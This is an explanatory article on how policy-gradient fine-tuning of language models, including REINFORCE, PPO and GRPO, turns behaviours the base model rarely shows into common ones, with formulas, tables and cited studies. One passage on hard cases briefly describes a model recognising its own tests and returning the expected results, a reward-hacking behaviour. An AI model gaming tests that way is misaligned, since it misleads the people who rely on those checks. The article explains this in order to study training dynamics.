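# How policy-gradient fine-tuning produces behaviour that pretraining data rarely or never contains

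## Language models, sampling and policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning that developers apply to a language model after it has learned to imitate text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers first used the method at scale to make chat assistants more pleasant and useful. Since late 2024 they have used it much more, mainly to produce models that reason at length before answering.

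During policy-gradient fine-tuning, the model trains on text that it wrote itself. This training sometimes produces behaviour that the pretraining data rarely or never contained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, lists what tends to appear when a run goes too far: answers that switch language, repeated text, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches a wildly wrong result. Language switching is common enough that several developers, including DeepSeek, give the model a small extra reward for staying in one language while it reasons. Nobody gave these models such answers to copy, which raises the question of how they learn to produce them from only their own output and a score.

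### From next tokens to whole completions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, which form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program draws a token at random from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

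One whole output in answer to a prompt, including any reasoning, is a completion. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and everything already written:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the completion, $y_1$ to $y_T$ its tokens in order and $\theta$ the model's weights. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over completions. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the completion has probability 0.02. If a completion has 1,000 tokens, each with a 90% chance, its probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so a model would practically never write that exact answer twice. The probability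 of a *behaviour*, such as getting the right answer or slipping into another language, is the sum of the probabilities of all the completions that show it. Davis and Recht (2025) define the chance of a correct answer this way in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to imitate a huge body of text, mostly from the web. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, such a model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about Germany and Italy. Developers usually then train the model to imitate a smaller set of question-and-answer examples, after which it replies that the capital is Paris.

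In work on reinforcement learning, "base model" often means whatever model the reinforcement learning starts from, which may have had only pretraining or a good deal more. For example, DeepSeek trained R1, one of the first well-documented reasoning models, on over 100,000 worked reasoning examples before its main reinforcement-learning run. Any claim that a behaviour is new relative to the base model therefore depends on what training the base model had already had.

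### Supervised and policy-gradient updates

Supervised training makes a given text more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, which splits into a sum over tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for example, the given texts are expert solutions to physics problems, and each update makes the expert's solution more probable, whether or not the model would ever have written it on its own.

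Policy-gradient training has no given text. It aims at a high average reward over the completions that the model itself samples, and the oldest algorithm for this, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right], \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - b(x)$$

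$J$ is the average reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make completion $y$ more probable, and supervised training uses the same quantity. The advantage $A$ is the completion's reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, such as the average reward for that prompt. The weights move along the gradient if the advantage is positive and against it if the advantage is negative, and they move further when the advantage is larger in magnitude. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over completions drawn from the current model. In practice, a batch of samples is used to estimate this average, and a learning rate scales the step.

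The logarithm corrects for how often each completion is sampled. Frequent completions appear in the batch more often than rare ones, so without a correction they would affect the update more merely because they are frequent. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and the division cancels that effect. The formula also uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it, so the reward can come from a person, another neural network or a program that returns pass or fail.

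Subtracting the same baseline from the reward of every completion to a prompt makes the gradient estimate from a small batch less noisy without changing the average gradient. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out this result for whole completions. When rewards are 0 or 1, a positive baseline also lowers the probability of wrong answers in a given batch by giving them a negative weight, whereas without a baseline they have zero weight and contribute nothing to the update.

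Davis and Recht write that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the examples. Conversely, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats supervised training as a policy gradient in which another model or a person wrote the completions and every advantage equals 1.

### One update by hand

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and the model can give only three completions: "54" with probability 60%, "58" with 30% and "56" with 10%. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average reward is then 0.1. If that average is the baseline, the advantage is +0.9 for "56" and −0.1 for each wrong answer.

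*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives how sampling one completion changes the logits. The sampled completion's logit changes by the learning rate times the advantage times one minus that completion's probability. Every other logit changes in the opposite direction, by the learning rate times the advantage times the probability of the completion that logit belongs to. A learning rate of 1 is far too large for real training but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. At that rate, sampling "56" raises its logit by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and lowers the other two by 0.54 and 0.27, so the changes sum to zero. Applying softmax to the new logits gives the second row of the table.

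| | "54" (wrong) | "58" (wrong) | "56" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| After sampling "56", advantage +0.9 | 43.5% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| After sampling "54", advantage −0.1 | 58.4% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| After a supervised update on "56" | 41.3% | 27.9% | 30.8% |

The third row shows the more likely case, since the model answers "54" six times in ten. The penalty slightly lowers the probability of "54", and most of the lost probability goes to "58", which is also wrong. A penalty on one answer gives no information about which of the others is right, and the lost probability goes mainly to those that were already likely.

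A single supervised update is much like the update in the second row, but the two differ in how often they happen. A supervised trainer can present "56" at every step, while a policy-gradient trainer can reinforce it only when the model samples it, which here happens once in ten samples. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that the change in a completion's logit, averaged over the model's own samples, is the completion's probability times its advantage. For "56" that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the model had given "56" a probability of one in a million, the supervised push would have been slightly larger, but the average policy-gradient push would have fallen to about 0.000001.

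*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes supervised training for giving a sample the model has already mastered the same weight as one it cannot yet solve. This is right about the weight but slightly overstates the waste, because by Li's formula the update shrinks as the probability of the sampled text approaches one.

What the model samples strictly limits what policy-gradient training can learn from. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the plain REINFORCE estimate is exactly zero unless the batch contains a correct response. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, training makes no progress, and no improvement to the algorithm changes this. Each update acts directly only on completions the model has just written, but it also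 changes what the model samples next, so many updates together can produce behaviour that the initial model almost never showed.

The three-answer example omits an important fact, which is that a real model has no separate parameter for each completion. All its completions, to all prompts, come from one set of weights, so an update that makes one answer more probable also shifts the probabilities of others. Li's formulas describe the intended change, but the actual change depends on the network's architecture.

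### PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE in its simple form samples a batch, takes one step and discards the batch. Sampling long completions takes a lot of compute, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was used in much of the early work on chat assistants, reuses each batch for several steps. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated model, so PPO multiplies each advantage by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO then clips this ratio. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 1.2 times its starting value for that batch, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.8 times that value.

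Because the cap is relative, it allows rare tokens only small absolute increases. Within a batch, a token at 60% probability can rise to 72%, while one at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. The cap applies to each batch separately. The next batch comes from the updated policy and the ratio starts again at 1, so the clipping rule doesn't limit how far the model can move over a whole run. Lambert adds that PPO and related algorithms often run with a single gradient step per batch, in which case clipping never takes effect.

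PPO gets its baseline from a second large network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need this network. The model writes a group of completions to the same prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline. Each completion's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one completion in eight is right, the average is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the advantages are about +2.6 for the right answer and −0.4 for each wrong one. If four in eight are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets more weight than a common one. Some researchers prefer to drop the division because it also increases the weight of prompts that the model nearly always gets right. When all eight completions earn the same reward,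 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Many developers therefore discard beforehand the problems that the starting model always or never solves.

Davis and Recht show that with right-or-wrong rewards, REINFORCE, GRPO and the simpler method of fine-tuning only on correct samples each perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. The function is the probability itself for REINFORCE and approximately the arcsine of its square root for GRPO. For a single question, each function is highest when the model puts all its probability on correct answers. The choice of function affects the path training takes and how much weight it gives each question, but Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of the functions to the plain probability.

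### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of completions and pick the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and then scores thousands of new completions. This suits requests such as explaining opportunity cost, where a good answer has to be clear and helpful and no answer key exists. However, the score only approximates human judgement, so it can keep rising after quality stops improving. Lambert regards this problem, called over-optimisation, as unavoidable with such rewards.

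Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. If the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it puts its final answer in a marked box, and a short program compares the contents with 77. For code, the program runs unit tests. Lambert considers these rewards less prone to over-optimisation. Developers also train on them for far longer and can return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually goes through its examples once or twice.

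An outcome reward scores only the final answer, whereas a process reward scores each intermediate step. The program that checks for 77 reads only the final number, so it gives the same reward whether the text before that number is tidy arithmetic, a mixture of languages or a lucky guess. With an outcome reward, GRPO applies a completion's advantage to every token in that completion.

Many runs also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy gives its own completions more probability than the reference model does. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

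## What it means for a behaviour to be outside the training data

Suppose that after policy-gradient training a model starts to answer English arithmetic questions with the working written in Latin. Someone who calls this behaviour "outside the training data" could be making any of five claims:

1. The exact text is absent. No document contains this solution word for word.
2. The kind of behaviour is absent. No document contains arithmetic worked in Latin.
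3. The behaviour is present but rare. A few scanned textbooks from the seventeenth century contain it.
4. The behaviour is present, but not in answer to such prompts. The textbooks are in Latin throughout, and nowhere does a Latin solution follow an English question.
5. The base model gives the behaviour a negligible probability. Asked in English, it works in Latin perhaps once in ten million answers.

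In this example, the exact text is almost certainly absent, while arithmetic in Latin certainly exists. Only the last claim is about a model rather than a body of text. It matters most for a policy-gradient run because the run learns from what the model samples and does not use the pretraining data.

### Exact strings and strict support

Almost any long answer is a new string. Any one 1,000-token completion is so improbable (about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ in the earlier example) that even a model without reinforcement learning constantly writes unseen text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that sequences of more than six words generated by early models almost never appeared in the training text. Of the models' word pairs, 2% to 3% were new, against 6% in human text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*,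 found the opposite pattern in the Pythia models, whose longer sequences were less novel than those of people. Whichever comparison is right, people also constantly write unseen strings, and a new string needs no special explanation.

A class of completions, such as all those that reach the right answer or all those that contain Latin, is a more useful unit than a single completion. A class can be probable even when each completion in it is improbable. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time and each correct completion has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, there must be more than 10⁴⁵ different correct completions.

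A model's support is the set of completions to which it gives a probability above zero. Softmax computes each token's probability from an exponential, which is positive for every finite logit, so every token has a positive probability at every position. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a model without truncated sampling gives a positive probability to every finite completion that the generation rules permit. The base model's support therefore already contains the Latin arithmetic, a correct proof of every theorem that has one within the length limit, and a thousand repetitions of the word "the". Training can neither add a completion to this set nor remove one, except when a probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Reinforcement learning therefore stays within the base model's support, as it would if it started from a network with random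 weights.

### Practical support, pass@k and coverage

What does vary is how long one has to wait for a behaviour. If it has probability $p$ in each sample, and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Probability per sample | 8 samples | 128 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 72% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 12% | 99.97% |
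| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 1.3% | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The practical support of a model is the set of behaviours likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples, so it depends on that number. Wu, Xuan and colleagues call a question accessible if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds a set threshold. Since nobody knows that chance exactly, they record whether at least one of $n$ samples passes the checker, then count the questions a model gains or loses in training.

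The usual summary of such tests is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ sampled completions. For one problem its expected value is the formula above with $k$ in place of $n$. In practice researchers draw a larger number of samples $N$, count the $C$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

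With 2 correct samples in 1,024, pass@1 is 0.2% and pass@128 is 23%.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues' tests of a small base model on a set of dice problems show how much depends on $k$. The model, which had already had supervised training on reasoning text written by DeepSeek's R1, solved none of the problems with one sample each, 2% with 8 samples, 32% with 128, 48% with 1,024 and all of them with 8,192. The whole set looks out of the model's reach at four samples, even though the result at 8,192 suggests it could already solve every problem.

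Some of those late successes may be guesses. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small post-trained model, on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Raising the number of samples per problem from 1,024 to 13,312 produced right answers to further problems, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning in these new solutions and found none of it valid. A blind guess among 1,000 numbers would be right about 13 times in 13,312 tries, so this isn't surprising. A model can have completions that reach the right number in its practical support without having any that reach it by a sound argument, and an outcome reward gives both kinds the same credit.

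If a behaviour doesn't appear in $n$ independent samples, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. The bound is the largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no successes in $n$ samples, which solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. The bound is 2.3% after 128 samples without a success and 0.037% after 8,192.

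Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the first of these numbers as a boundary. A model's "null set" contains the problems it has less than about a 2.3% chance of solving, and its "feasible set" contains those it has at least a one in eight chance of solving. This is fine as a working convention, but they also describe the null set as disconnected from anything the model can reach, and 128 samples can't support that. A behaviour with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample will be absent from all 128 more than a quarter of the time, yet it would occur constantly during a training run.

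The rule also gives only an upper bound. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that once a probability is well below $1/n$, plain sampling with $n$ samples cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Differences of this size can determine whether a behaviour ever appears during training. Suppose a run samples 512 completions at each of 1,000 steps, or 512,000 in all, and assume for simplicity that the behaviour's probability stays constant. A test of 8,192 samples would probably miss the behaviour at either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰ per sample, since even at 10⁻⁵ it has only an 8% chance of appearing in the test. Its chance of appearing at least once in the run is 99.4% at 10⁻⁵ and 0.005% at 10⁻¹⁰.

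*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses generation at intervals and moves the remaining samples to the unfinished texts that are likelier to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activations. The method needs no extra training and estimated the probabilities of rare safety failures more efficiently than plain sampling. Anyone with access to the model can calculate the probability of a single given completion without sampling, by running the text through the model and multiplying the token probabilities. Estimation is needed only for classes of completions with too many members to list.

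Coverage describes the same waiting time across a whole set of prompts. Huang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of best-scoring completions to prompt $x$. The fraction is the number of samples needed, on average, to see one of them, so a small value means good coverage. Hard prompts dominate it. If a model answers one prompt correctly half the time and another once in a thousand tries, its average success rate is a respectable 25%, but its coverage is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501. Huang and colleagues show that if one draws $N$ samples per prompt and keeps the best, the chance of missing a best-scoring completion is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi / N$. With about 5,000 samples per prompt, the model in this example would miss at most 10% of the time.

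### How temperature and truncation change the answer

All these quantities depend on how a program draws the tokens. The program divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and one above 1 flattens the distribution. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1, the rarer one falls to 0.05% at 0.6 and rises to 9% at 2. At 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has only one completion.

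Truncated sampling discards unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total, and min-p drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Any completion containing a discarded token has zero probability, so strict support no longer includes every completion. Wu, Xuan and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Under those settings the 1% token in the example can never appear, but a training run that samples at temperature 1 without truncation would draw it about once in every hundred visits to that position. A behaviour can therefore be absent from a base model's test results and still appear regularly in training.

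Some training runs also truncate the distribution they sample from. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) surveys the software and published recipes for such training. Of 55 entries that disclose their sampler, seven truncate the distribution or change its temperature without correcting the update for it. One training framework, ROLL, keeps at most 50 tokens and 70% of the probability at each step.

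Even so, the discarded tokens' probabilities change during training. Wang, Steeves and Liu show that when penalties outweigh rewards over the sampled tokens, an uncorrected update lowers the probabilities of the kept tokens and so raises those of the discarded ones. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model under truncated sampling and counted over-length answers as failures. Its token choices became increasingly random, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 46% to zero within 50 steps. The same rule caused no such drift in short comparison runs with exact sampling. So a token that the sampler excludes at one point in training may be permitted later.

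Raising the sampling temperature can help a model produce correct answers it would otherwise miss, but raising it too far makes them rarer again. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models. When always choosing the most likely token gave the right answer, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. When it gave a wrong answer, the rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell.

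The peak varies between questions, and Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe argue from this that some problems can be solved only at particular temperatures. Their example is weak evidence for this. Qwen3-4B solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9, but if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing no successes at 0.9. Orly and colleagues find that spreading samples over several temperatures usually improves results only modestly compared with using one temperature chosen to suit the number of samples.

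### Four hard cases

A model can write a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data without doing anything unusual. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) compares a sentence about a pond in a Montreal park filled to the brim with Diet Coke to a line of half-English gibberish. Presumably neither string has ever occurred in any body of text, yet any speaker of English would call the first far more probable. Statements that something odd has happened in a park are common in the data, so the pond sentence is new only as a string.

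Training data can describe a behaviour but rarely show anyone doing it. For example, programmers' forums explain how a program could recognise its own tests and return the expected results, but few documents show someone doing this when asked to fix a bug. A search by topic would find the trick, while a search for examples of someone using it would find very little. The behaviour is therefore both "present but rare" and "not in answer to such prompts".

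Good habits can also be widely recommended but rarely demonstrated. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examined 200,000 documents sampled from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and checking one's work appear infrequently, although many textbooks recommend both. Published solutions mostly leave out false starts. A description may still affect later training, since a model that has read how to do something may occasionally do it without an example to copy.

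A behaviour can be outside the training data because an ordinary word appears thousands of times too often. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens of the data and, after training, one in a hundred tokens of the model's output. Each sentence that contains it may be normal, but a 1,000-token completion now has about ten occurrences on average instead of 0.001. If occurrences were independent, the chance of ten or more at the old rate would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. Real texts repeat their words, so the true probability is much higher, but the base model would still rarely produce a 1,000-token completion with ten or more uses.

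Now suppose instead that the trained model uses the word exactly once in every completion. At the old rate, about one base-model completion in a thousand would contain it, so no single output looks strange. The change appears only in the average over many outputs. Practical support covers only whether a behaviour can appear at all, so detecting this change requires comparing frequencies.

**An ordinary word with a new meaning.** Suppose a model's reasoning comes to use "lantern" to mean "go back and check the last step". A search of the training data would find many uses of "lantern" but none with this meaning, so the behaviour is absent even though the word is present. The base model's probabilities may not reveal this. "Now lantern the sum" would score low because the grammar is odd, but "the lantern holds" could pass as a slightly poetic phrase. To tell which completions use the new sense,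 a reader has to look at how the word is used across many of them, for instance by checking whether the text after it returns to the previous step.

### Why the base model stands in for the data, and where this misleads

Searching the training data would be the direct way to settle the claims about it, but outsiders can seldom do this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, lists training data among the subjects they are most opaque about. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the training data for its OLMo family of models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all 3.2 billion training documents, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds. In one case, the tool found a line of arithmetic from OLMo's solution to a contest problem word for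 word in the post-training data.

The tool finds only verbatim matches, so it can settle whether an exact string is present, which is the least informative of the five questions. Its makers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Finding a kind of behaviour means reading documents, and nobody can read 3.2 billion of them. Researchers can read a random sample, but by the rule of three, a behaviour missing from 200,000 documents could still occur in 48,000 of the 3.2 billion.

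*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tokenisation as an indirect sign of whether a string is outside the training data. Tokenisers are built to store common text in few tokens, so a string that splits into many small tokens probably resembles little in the data. This works for strange spellings but would miss the new sense of "lantern".

Researchers therefore usually measure how probable the behaviour is under the base model, rather than how common it is in the data. Some theory supports this substitution. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that next-token training tends to give a model good coverage of whatever its data covers, and they see little hope of good coverage on a task that the data doesn't cover. Their measure is the share of responses, drawn from the data's distribution, that the model makes at least $N$ times less probable than the data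 does. But they stress that in general nobody can compute it, because the data's true probabilities are unknown. A low probability under the base model may mean that the behaviour is rare in the data, or that the model learned it badly. If correct answers make up 10% of the data's responses to a question and the model makes them a hundred times less probable, it will give one only about once in a thousand samples.

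LeBrun and colleagues measured this kind of error in a constructed case where the true probabilities were known. They used one language model to generate text, treated its output as an artificial language, and trained other models on it. The new models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of scrambled ones. The models were the size of GPT-2, and more training data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. If something similar holds for larger models, a base model writes garbled text more often than its data warrants, and this error may be the source of some of the strange output that fine-tuning later amplifies.

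A model can also fail a test because of how it formats its answer. On the dice problems, the small base model tended to write fractions in a typesetting notation, while the checker was written for a plain slash. Wu, Xuan and colleagues had to rewrite the prompts and the answer extraction to make the comparison fair. Otherwise, correct answers in the wrong notation would have made it look as if the model lacked the behaviour.

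Finally, the substitution fails when the base model has had more than pretraining. The same dice-solving model had learned from R1's reasoning text, so if it backtracks readily, that is weak evidence of how often people backtrack on the web. A claim about pretraining data should be tested on a model that has had only pretraining, using a prompt in a form that such a model can continue.

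## How sampling and reinforcement make a rare behaviour common

A behaviour that a base model shows in one completion out of a thousand can end up in almost every completion, and a very small model is enough to explain how. Suppose the reward is 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 otherwise, and a single logit $z$ sets the behaviour's probability $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the softmax with only two options, showing the behaviour and not showing it. The average reward is then simply $p$.

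### The growth equation and the plateau

The gradient of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so each update raises the logit by the learning rate times $p(1-p)$. A small change in the logit in turn changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Together these give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

The growth of a rare behaviour depends on the square of its probability, $p$. One factor of $p$ arises because training can reinforce the behaviour only when the model samples it. The other comes from the softmax, because raising a logit by a fixed amount multiplies a small probability by a roughly fixed factor, which adds very little to it. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives this second factor for a single sampled token, whose probability changes, to a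 first approximation, in proportion to its current value.

Solving the equation gives the time needed to go from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half:

$$T_{1/2} = \frac{1}{p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0}$$

When $p_0$ is small, the first term is far larger than the others, so a behaviour that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. For a start at 0.1%, the equation gives these times:

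| Probability reached | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 501 |
| 1% | 905 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,013 |
| 90% | 1,026 |

The increase from 0.1% to 0.2% takes half of the time the behaviour needs to reach 50%, and it is too small to notice on a graph. The climb from 10% to 90% takes less than 3% of the run. The update rule is the same throughout, but the reward curve looks flat for a long time and then jumps. Someone watching it might conclude that the model had suddenly discovered something, although the model was already showing the behaviour occasionally during the flat part.

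Supervised training on examples of the behaviour would remove the factor of $p$ that comes from sampling. The time for $p$ to reach one half would then be about 8 instead of 1,013, and it would grow only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$.

The same arithmetic affects which problems a model learns first. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) treats $p(1-p)$ as the weight that plain policy-gradient training gives to each prompt. The weight is 0.25 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 0.001 for one that it solves once in a thousand tries. On a mixed set of problems, the model therefore improves much faster on those of medium difficulty. Many published variants of the algorithm multiply the weight by some function of $p$ to favour harder prompts. MaxRL, for example, divides it by $p$, which in principle cancels the sampling factor.

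### Lone successes and empty groups

The growth equation describes an average over infinitely many samples, while a GRPO trainer samples only a small group. With 16 completions and $p = 0.001$, the chance that a group contains at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6% (one group in 63). Groups without a success contribute nothing to the update.

When only one of 16 completions succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. In general, when $m$ of $K$ completions succeed, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(K-m)/m}$ (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*).

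Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the update averages over the group. A lone success in a group then raises the single logit by 0.24, which multiplies the probability by about 1.27. The average wait for the next success falls from about 63 groups to 49, and the next two successes shorten it to about 39 and then 30. Reaching a probability of one half takes roughly 300 groups, and about half of them come before the third success. The actual waits vary widely, so two runs that differ only in random seed can leave the plateau at quite different times.

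GRPO's extra weight for rare successes only partly solves the problem. With infinitely large groups, the average push on the logit would be the square root of $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.001$ that is 0.032, against 0.001 without the division by the standard deviation. With groups of 16, the average push is only about 0.0039, because nearly all groups contain no successes and so contribute nothing. This makes GRPO about four times faster in this example. But Phan and colleagues prove that for any fixed group size the average signal shrinks at least in proportion to $p$, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer still takes about ten times as long.

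The wait for a rare behaviour to appear depends on the number of completions sampled, not the number of updates. If a run samples 512 completions per update and the behaviour would help on every prompt, it appears in about 40% of updates even when its probability per completion is only $p = 0.001$. Reinforcement can therefore start much sooner for a general habit, such as checking an answer, than for the solution to one particular problem.

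Uninformative groups are common even when the behaviour isn't especially rare. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes three GRPO runs with groups of eight. On average, only 44% of groups had any difference in reward during the first 50 updates, and 40% during the last 50. In nearly all the other groups, the answers were all wrong or all right. Accuracy on held-out examples rose from 21.4% to 25.0% by update 150, then only to 25.4% by update 300. The shortage of informative groups is consistent with this early plateau but may not have caused it. The runs also used a KL penalty, which can move the policy even when all the rewards in a group are equal.

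Phan and colleagues built a simulation in which hard problems give almost no signal. Each hard problem contains four difficult decisions with 16 options each, and the untrained policy chooses among them at random. It gets all four right about once in 65,000 tries, and a full solution also requires other correct decisions. Initially, the policy skips the reasoning a fifth of the time and guesses one of 100 answers. A lucky guess therefore has a probability of 0.2%, over a hundred times that of a reasoned solution. The trainer draws about 1,500 completions to hard problems over the whole run, so at the initial probabilities one would expect about three lucky guesses and no reasoned solutions. Plain GRPO learned the easy problems and made no progress on the hard ones.

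One remedy is to help the model sample better answers. After the model fails, Phan and colleagues show it part of a reference solution as a hint, and keep a guided answer only if it scores higher than every unguided one. They then train the model to give that answer to the prompt without the hint. In a one-logit model like the one above, they prove that plain GRPO needs on the order of $1/p_0$ visits to a prompt, while their method needs on the order of $\log(1/p_0)$. The proof assumes that a strong enough hint gives the model a fixed minimum chance of success, so the advantage disappears if hints don't help.

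Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, try another remedy, adding a bonus for completions whose internal representations differ from those of the others in the group. Rewards then differ even when every answer in the group is wrong, so the policy keeps updating. However, the bonus favours unusual answers whether or not they are correct.

### The samples come from the updated policy

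With one logit, training can only shift probability between two fixed options. But many behaviours come in degrees, and repeated updates can make them far more extreme than anything the starting model would produce.

Take the number of times a completion goes back to re-check a step. Suppose that for the starting model this number follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 (treating it as a continuous quantity for simplicity), and that the reward equals the number of re-checks. Let training adjust a single weight $\theta$, which adds $\theta$ times the number of re-checks to each completion's logit. The policy gradient for this weight is

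$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - b)(x - \mu)\right] = \text{Var}(x) = 1$$

where $x$ is the number of re-checks, $\mu$ its current mean and $b$ the baseline. Raising $\theta$ by some amount moves the whole bell curve up by the same amount and leaves its width unchanged. At a learning rate of 0.5, every update therefore raises the mean by half a standard deviation, however far it has already moved.

| Updates | Mean number of re-checks | Chance that a completion exceeds this mean: starting model | Chance that a completion exceeds this mean: policy one update earlier |
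|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 10 | 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 31% |
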